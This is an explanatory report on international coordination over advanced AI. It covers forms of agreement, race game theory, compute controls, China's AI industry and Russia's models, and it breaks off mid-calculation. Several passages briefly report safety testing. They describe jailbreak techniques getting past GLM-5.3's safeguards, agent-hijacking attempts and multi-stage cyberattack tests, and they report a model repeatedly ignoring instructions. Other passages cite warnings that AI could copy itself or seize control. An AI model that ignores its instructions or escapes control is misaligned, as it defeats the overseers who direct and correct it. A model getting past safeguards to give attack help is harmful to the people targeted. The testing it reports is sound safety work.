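# Coordination on advanced AI among the United States, China, Russia and other states, and why they share no statement of purpose

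## What states would have to agree on, and the forms agreement can take

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, most of them American or Chinese, and their governments compete for the wealth and military strength they expect the models to bring. International coordination on advanced AI means efforts by those governments, and by others that would be affected, to agree on limits, safeguards or common aims. Since 2023 governments have held summits, passed United Nations resolutions, negotiated over military uses and put AI on the agenda of meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. The United States, China and Russia still share no statement of what they are developing advanced AI for.

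### Four things to coordinate on

Officials who call for "cooperation" or "guardrails" often don't specify what they want the other side to do. They could be asking for at least four things, which differ greatly in how much a state would have to give up.

The least demanding form of agreement is to tell each other when something goes wrong. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for this purpose. Even this requires the parties to settle what counts as an incident, how large it must be before anyone has to report it, and who receives which details. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats a common definition as a necessary first step, partly because existing public databases draw on news reports and so miss incidents that companies keep quiet. States also have a reason to withhold details, because information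 that makes AI safer often helps a rival build more capable AI. For example, an honest account of how a model broke out of a test environment also reveals what the model can do. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) raises this problem even for exchanges among friendly governments.

Common safety standards go a step further by having states test models in comparable ways, or protect model weights (the trained parameters, whose theft hands over the whole model) to an agreed level. Rivals could write a security standard together without showing each other their weights. The British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, planned a common approach to testing and at least one joint exercise on a public model, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). States can share standards without having identical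 laws, and *Physical AI* (2026) sets the more modest goal of compatible safety evidence and investigation procedures. These standards would not limit how fast a state develops AI.

States could agree to limit how AI is used or how it is developed. A limit on use might require that a person make certain decisions, above all the decision to use force. A limit on development might cap the size of training runs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a comprehensive limit on development, in which states prohibit training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would undermine the cap, and let other states check all of these measures. He argues that slowing AI down requires largely the same mechanisms as halting it. States would also have to define what counts as slow. Leicht and Singer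 (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list some possible definitions (a threshold of model capability, a ration of computing power, a fixed split between running current models and developing new ones) and note that the industry had not settled on any.

Finally, states could build advanced AI together, pooling chips and researchers and sharing the results. Proposals range from a partnership of American allies to a single worldwide project. A partnership of allies would bring its members closer together but intensify their competition with other states.

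### From a spoken remark to a treaty

A leader's remark to reporters usually does not legally bind the state. In 1974, however, the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew general principles from that judgment and similar cases. Under these principles, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the country by a public declaration, spoken or written, if its terms are clear and specific and show an intention to be bound. If its scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly, and it imposes no duty on other states unless they clearly accept it. A president's announcement that the country would train no model above a stated size might therefore be legally binding, but a promise of "guardrails" is almost certainly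 too vague to be.

The next form is the joint statement, a text that governments issue after a meeting to record what they agreed or intend. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) lists the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 among the famous examples. In it, the United States and China pledged to conduct relations on principles such as non-aggression. A joint statement creates no legal duty, but it does give both sides a single text they have accepted. Governments sometimes avoid even that. When Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on cybersecurity in 2015, each government announced it in its own text, and the underlying agreement was still unpublished eight years later.

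A political declaration, like a joint statement, has no legal force, but it tends to set out lasting principles, and more governments can often join later. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and human rights in Europe, is the classic example. A state that breaks such a declaration owes no reparations, though its reputation may suffer and other states may stop honoring their own commitments.

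A memorandum of understanding can look like a treaty, with numbered articles, a starting date and a procedure for disputes. It is usually not binding, but its title does not determine this. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns negotiators that the United States has signed memoranda it considers binding, and advises them to write "should" or "intend to" instead of "shall" when they want no legal duty. Governments sometimes disagree about whether a text is binding, by mistake or by choice. In the 1990s Washington regarded certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain as binding, but its three partners did not. With the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran was the party that insisted the text was binding. The International Law Commission is now drafting conclusions on the matter. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported the position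 that the Commission's drafting committee had reached in June. Under that position, whether a text is binding depends on what the participants intended in each case, and a clause stating that it is non-binding is normally, but not always, enough to show their intent.

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The parties must carry it out, and a state injured by a breach is entitled to remedies such as reparations and countermeasures. A framework convention is a treaty in which the parties first accept general duties and institutions and leave the detailed rules to later protocols.

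American law pushes presidents toward less formal agreements. A treaty under the Constitution needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and John Kerry, as secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that getting one through had become "physically impossible". Bradley and colleagues report that Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, while Joe Biden's had sent three in total by the end of 2022. The absence of an American-backed AI treaty is therefore weak evidence of what the US government thinks about AI. US law requires the executive to write down the substance of a binding oral agreement but has no explicit rule of that kind for a non-binding one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Two presidents could therefore reach a non-binding understanding on AI that is recorded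 only in their aides' notes.

Non-binding agreements can still work. The Basel Accords on bank capital bind no state, yet regulators in many countries have written them into binding domestic rules. Such agreements suit standards, because most states want to share a standard once it exists. Limits are harder, because each side has reason to fear that the other will cheat. Legal force does little to reduce that fear, and verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, does more. The Iran nuclear deal had inspections even though Washington considered it non-binding, and a treaty can lack them. A treaty with verification is the strongest form because it combines legal force with a way to detect cheating.

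### A shared purpose and a shared list of fears

In a shared mission statement, governments state a common purpose for developing advanced AI, beyond a list of risks to avoid. The Atlantic Charter of 1941 is an example from another field. In this non-binding joint declaration, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set out their aims for the world after the war.

Agreeing on a list of risks requires much less. Before Donald Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. Two governments can acknowledge this while each builds AI to dominate the other. The United States and China both want to keep terrorists from getting instructions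 for making weapons, but neither has told the other what its own AI systems are for.

Existing international texts fall somewhere in between. According to *Physical AI*, the declarations from the 2023 Bletchley and 2024 Seoul summits combine cooperation on safety with broader development goals, China's 2024 declaration and 2025 action plan call for safe and inclusive development, and the Council of Europe's convention ties AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These are purposes of a sort, and they can be tested by whether they rule out anything a signatory might otherwise want, such as a decisive military lead, though "inclusive development" on its own rules out very little.

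States can agree on limits without a common purpose. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this point in *The Manhattan Trap* about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all tasks. They argue that a government need not care about humanity as a whole to refrain from building such a system, as long as it expects that doing so would endanger its own survival, but it is harder to establish whether governments expect this.

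### The race problem

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. Mutual restraint pays each of them 3. Mutual racing pays each 1, since both have spent heavily and taken risks without gaining a lead. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. From state A's side the payoffs are these:

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
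| State A races | 4 | 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both race and each ends with 1, when each would have had 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing however much it trusts B. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always 1 more.

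Suppose an unsafe system also harms whoever builds it, so that racing alone is worth 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. A now prefers restraint if B holds back (3 against 2) but still prefers to race if B races (1 against 0). The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one results depends on trust. Restraint is A's better choice when 3*p* exceeds 2*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when A thinks B is more likely than not to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

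They argue that a race to superintelligence has this second structure. They reason that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect rivals to consider attacking the project before it succeeds, and should expect a loss of control to be ruinous for the builder. In their example, a state scores 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. (The printed table, read in the usual way, has the last two the wrong way round.) With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. States need less trust in each other to hold back when both have more to lose from a race.

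The harm to the builder has to be large, though, and the same paper gives an example where it isn't large enough. A government puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10 per cent, and the chance that China builds one if it abstains at 20 per cent. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) presents a similar problem. Two players who are always safe finish with 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe finish with 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they survive their accumulated risk. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, mutual safety scores more in total, but the unsafe move still earns more points in every round.

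Part of the dispute is over which game the states are in. Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads on AI "wins", which matches the first table. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as games in which the players mainly need to pick the same option. This classification would explain why states agree on standards more easily than on limits. It may be out of date within a year or two, because the payoffs depend on what governments believe about the technology. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September 2026 calls by American company heads for slower development as "fearmongering", but Singer suggests in Leicht and Singer that this could change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

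The mutual restraint possible under the second table fails if even one state believes the first. If A thinks racing alone is worth 4, it races whatever B does, and B has to race too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint. With the numbers above, B has reason to race even if it thinks A is only slightly more likely than not to hold this view.

This problem is a case of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. What one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, they respond in kind, and all end up worse off although none wanted a fight. AI is prone to this because the same data centre can serve a hospital, a chatbot and an air force, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. Letting inspectors in would help, but it could also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence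 project would be separate from ordinary AI work and so easier to inspect. That seems optimistic, because the leading AI companies sell to the public and also supply the government.

### Why compute comes first

Most proposals for limits start with compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The other main inputs are data, algorithms and the talent of researchers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares them on four properties that matter to a regulator:

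| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Can its holder shut others out? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can officials measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

A cluster of 20,000 leading chips, large for early 2024, drew more than 25 megawatts, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access to it, but a published algorithm can't be withdrawn. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent, and free countries rightly limit what the state may do to people for what they know. A few companies also dominate the chip supply chain. The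 Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Barnett found that the chain was still extremely concentrated in August 2026.

Controlling compute lets states restrict the training of AI models much more effectively than their use. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, come to about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. He therefore wants states to stop dangerous models before they are trained.

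A cap on compute also becomes less effective each year, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The estimates he collects put that reduction at a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years at the low end of that range, or about 28 in two years at the high end. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and monitoring smaller clusters, and this would no longer work if one consumer chip ever became enough.

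## China's AI industry and its government's view of the risks

Chinese AI companies have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, yet their best models trail the best American ones by only months. They release most of these as open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run or alter. An agreement to limit AI that left China out would probably lose much of its effect within a year or so, depending on how close Chinese developers are. Whether the Chinese government would join depends partly on the risks it sees in AI.

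### The companies and why they give their models away

Three young companies built the Chinese models that drew the most attention in 2026. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released V4 Pro in April. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), values the company at $7 billion on listing and about $65 billion in July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. Moonshot, in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 in July, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4.

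The big internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance build their own model families, called Qwen, Hunyuan and Doubao respectively, and can offer them to hundreds of millions of existing users. They are less consistent about openness. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed, and ByteDance has kept most of its best models closed.

China's government favours the open release of AI models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China's State Council had ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quoted researchers at a state academy who described the approach as cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees concluded that Beijing wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese models.

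A commercial explanation fits the same facts. A developer gains by letting foreign customers run its model on their own machines if it is little known abroad, if those customers would rather not send data to Chinese servers, and if it lacks the chips to serve them all. Price also helps. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a leading text comparison and cost 40 per cent less. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models.

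China's state semiconductor fund was also negotiating to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, according to a May report included in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news. The deal would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of language models. If the state owned part of DeepSeek, it might care more about who gets the company's best work. The House committees found that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

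### How far behind the American frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score and measures how long Chinese models take to reach scores that American models have already achieved. CAISI runs its own tests and applies item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate a score for each model's ability and each task's difficulty, so it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that had solved a task half the time would solve it ten times out of eleven.

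By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made a similar comparison for hacking skills alone, as has Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Their results, with those of Epoch AI and CAISI, are as follows:

| Measured by | Models | Field | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
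| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from matching each model to the American model closest to it in capability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

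Other estimates of the gap are much smaller, partly because they use percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October. But percentage gaps shrink when the strongest models approach full marks, even if they differ widely on harder work, so the apparent gap depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's own results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3 per cent on three school mathematics contests and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 97.4, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language they scored 41.7 and 80.1.

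Developers also choose tests on which their models do well. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it nearer the older GPT-5, The Decoder reported, with the largest shortfalls in abstract reasoning, hacking and software. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark, whose questions no developer could have trained on. Public benchmarks leak into training data, and companies can deliberately optimize for them.

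Assessments disagreed most sharply over Moonshot's Kimi K3. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 in 30 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Claude Fable 5 in 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It ranked third in the independent Artificial Analysis index, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up". But British and American government testers found that K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The index and the government assessment can both be right, because the index is broad and the assessment tested one demanding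 skill.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest when a Chinese company releases a strong model, and it grows with each American release until the next Chinese one. Fedasiuk wrote about K3 in the summer. By 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

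Distillation complicates any forecast from these numbers. The House committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, data and staff from what they derive from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They argue that anyone considering an American slowdown should ask how it would change the gap. A company that depends on copying the leader would slow if the leader slowed or blocked the copying, while one that could have built the same model alone would catch up in seven months or less. The published gap figures cannot be used to tell these cases apart, and few people outside the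 companies can do so. The figures do suggest that Chinese models currently lag by about four to eight months on demanding tests.

### Chips and power

Compute is the input China lacks most. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that embargoes on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and domestic suppliers have made up part of the shortfall. According to a Chinese trade report cited in ETO's digest, domestic chipmakers took a record 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in 2025. That figure is plausible only for the Chinese market, since the American company Nvidia dominates sales nearly everywhere else, but the digest describes it as a share of global shipments.

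Huawei is the largest of these suppliers. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it makes fine circuits with older ones, which wastes more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and his estimate is now old. Huawei has since published plans for further Ascend generations through 2028. The estimate is still useful as a rough guide to scale. Barnett put the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000, so even 200,000 weaker chips would cover a few large training runs. They would not be enough to serve hundreds of millions of users as well, which is another reason to let customers run the models themselves.

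China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice the American total. Yet the International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for about 45 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity use that year and China for about 25 per cent. China could therefore power many more data centres if it had the chips, while American companies have the chips but struggle to connect them to the grid. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American lead, so Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse it. Washington might fear that any arrangement which gave China more chips would remove the only serious constraint on its rival.

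### Rules, tests and the meaning of safety

China regulates AI services for the public more tightly than the United States does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard calls for developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. Most of the risks it lists concern content, from subversion of the state to discrimination and false advertising. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated material. But the 2023 measures exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they leave the training of dangerous models largely unregulated.

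A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The first edition mentioned the possibility that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The revision gives more attention to loss of control and to AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework is guidance that companies are not required to follow.

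Western readers can easily read too much into the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Officials use it for censorship and state secrets as well as for accidents. Seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed an AI *anquan* pledge in December 2024. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the term has begun to include international worries about existential risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, considers much of this convergence imagined and treats the pledge as a perfect example. Companies' conduct is better evidence than their use of the word, but that evidence is mixed.

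Z.ai published no safeguard results with GLM-5.2, so CAISI tested the model itself. The model refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. When it worked as an agent, none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it. CAISI regards these results as a best case, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model so that it no longer refuses.

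The company was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai judged the model so capable at exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai used the time for testing with vetted security partners, then released the weights under a permissive licence. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* had imagined a worse scenario, in which the company published such a model within hours of announcing it.

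Two weeks gives defenders a little time but doesn't make the model any safer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants stricter rules for open models, but other testers also found cause for concern. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

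In late September and early October, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the House committees cite, they used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. China's own banks could be attacked in the same way, because once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, criminals inside China can use them too. That risk may do more to change Chinese officials' attitudes than any foreign argument about superintelligence.

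### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published an article about an "intelligence explosion". The article warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Among the reactions collected in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers understood the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not mean machines that improve themselves at an accelerating rate. The article's warning about human survival does not depend on which translation is used.

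Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee and regularly prints Xi's speeches. Its editors are unlikely to publish such a claim carelessly, especially in the week of a summit with AI on the agenda. On this reading, the leadership was preparing officials for a change of policy or telling Washington that it took the danger seriously.

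*Qiushi* sometimes publishes essays that explore a question without settling it, so the article may not represent the journal's own view, though some readers may take it that way. The article did not call for slower development. China's official record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little.

The idea had already been circulating in official media. In January, *People's Daily* ran a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). In September, the state outlet Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report (translated in Cowhig 2026) on Anthropic researchers who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, but the report presented this as an American fear. The warning in *Qiushi* was similar but carried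 more authority, because the journal put it before the Party's own officials.

The article shows that a Party journal can discuss human extinction by AI as a serious possibility, which makes it easier for Chinese officials to raise the subject with foreigners. But it does not commit anyone to anything, and for now it is safer not to conclude from it that policy has changed. The same language in a Politburo statement or a State Council regulation would be much stronger evidence of a change.

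### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot unless China does too, and China won't. For years, some AI experts undermined this argument by insisting that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, will arrive soon and change everything.

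The case for that view rests largely on what Beijing publishes. Its plans focus on getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and they set targets for adoption but none for superintelligence. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, concludes that the two countries are pursuing different goals, and expects Xi to answer a request for restraint by telling the Americans to deal with their own runaway AI. Chinese companies' open release of their models also supports this view. A government that expected the next few models to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its companies give them to everyone, including the Pentagon.

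None of this is conclusive. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's interest in economic deployment means it does not believe in AGI, since a state can want AGI as well. A company trailing the leader would publish open weights anyway to win customers, and it may stop once it catches up.

Chinese executives now sound much like American ones when they discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls this the dominant working theory of the leading American laboratories. OpenAI's Sam Altman has aimed for AI that could build its own successor by 2028. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist describes recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company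 conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled": they expect AI to match people but give less thought to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. Wu's speech is a counterexample, at least in words. If the description fits most of the other companies, it isn't reassuring, because engineers who see self-improvement as ordinary engineering have little reason to stop before it works and would be less likely to prepare for losing control of AI.

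The claim that China is not racing is therefore reasonable as a description of the government's published plans but wrong about at least some of its companies. This difference may matter little to the United States, because a Chinese company that wants only to sell a good coding assistant will still try to match each American release. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries kept building more powerful models while voicing concern about them. But a government without its own plan for superintelligence gives up less by agreeing to forgo it, so Beijing could make that promise more easily than Washington could, provided that it was also willing to restrain Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies.

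## AI in Russia and North Korea

Neither Russia nor North Korea builds models that compete with the best American or Chinese ones, but both could still matter to an agreement. Russia can block decisions in several international bodies, North Korea runs the world's most successful state theft operations, and either can download the models Chinese companies publish. The evidence on both countries is poorer than the evidence on China. Most figures on Russian models come from the companies that built them, and most of what outsiders know about North Korea comes from its own propaganda or from the governments and companies it has attacked.

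### Sber, Yandex and the models they build on

Sber and Yandex lead AI development in Russia. Sber is the country's largest bank, and the state's National Wealth Fund holds 50 per cent plus one voting share in it. Yandex runs the main Russian search engine.

Sber released its GigaChat 4 model on 26 November 2026 at its annual AI Journey conference in Moscow. Antipov (2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*) reports that the model has 708 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word), and that its licence lets anyone use, alter or sell it. Sber's representatives told CNews (*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4*, 2026) that the world's leading models could already carry out long tasks with software tools, and that a Russian model now could too.

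A Sber press release in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026) puts the model level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks and ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in Russian conversation, by 86 points to 82. The individual tests that Antipov and Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, took from Sber's technical report are much less even:

| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 |
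|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 71.3 | 61.8 |
| HLE (hard academic questions) | 23.9 | 43.4 |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 35.4 | 74.3 |

Faisal points out that Sber did not compare GigaChat 4 with the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8.

Sber's GigaChat 4 scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had the same score a year earlier, in November 2025. In September 2026, *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini* (Dexter, 2026) presented Sber's previous reasoning model as Russia's answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had come out in January and April 2025. These comparisons suggest that Sber is roughly a year to a year and a half behind the United States, and probably further behind on long projects.

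The press release calls GigaChat 4's architecture proprietary, but its main parts are public. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. According to Faisal, 48 of GigaChat 4's layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia that keeps a running summary of fixed size. Another 16 use DeepSeek's method of looking back only at the most relevant passages. The model also divides part of its work among 256 specialised sub-networks and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that always runs, as DeepSeek's V3 did in 2024.

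Developers normally borrow published designs, which is different from reusing another company's trained weights. Sber published intermediate versions from the training run along with the finished model, which is decent evidence that it did the training itself. Other Russian developers have started from Chinese weights. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in early 2025, and the online bank T-Bank built its T-Pro models on Qwen.

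Yandex has since tried to show that it can do without this help. In September 2026 it released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which has 80 billion parameters. Darth Sahara's *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (2026) reports that Yandex trained it on its own data without starting from anyone else's weights, and that the model beat DeepSeek and Nvidia models with twice as many active parameters at code and contest mathematics. Those rivals must have been small, because the Yandex model has only 3 billion active parameters (Монахова, *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM*). Alibaba had released a Qwen model with the same total and active sizes a year before. Open Systems' *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026) describes the release as an experiment for a reasoning model that Yandex had not yet finished.

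### Chips, people and money

Russia cannot make advanced AI chips. Its first lithography machine, which officials announced in 2024, produces circuits of a mid-1990s kind. TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia. Yandex and Sber had bought several thousand Nvidia A100 chips before then, and more chips have arrived since. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers of a type that holds eight top Nvidia or AMD chips. If the servers were full, they contained nearly 8,900 chips.

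That may be more than Sber needed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Antipov gives a target of about 20 trillion training tokens for GigaChat 4, so the main run would have taken

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

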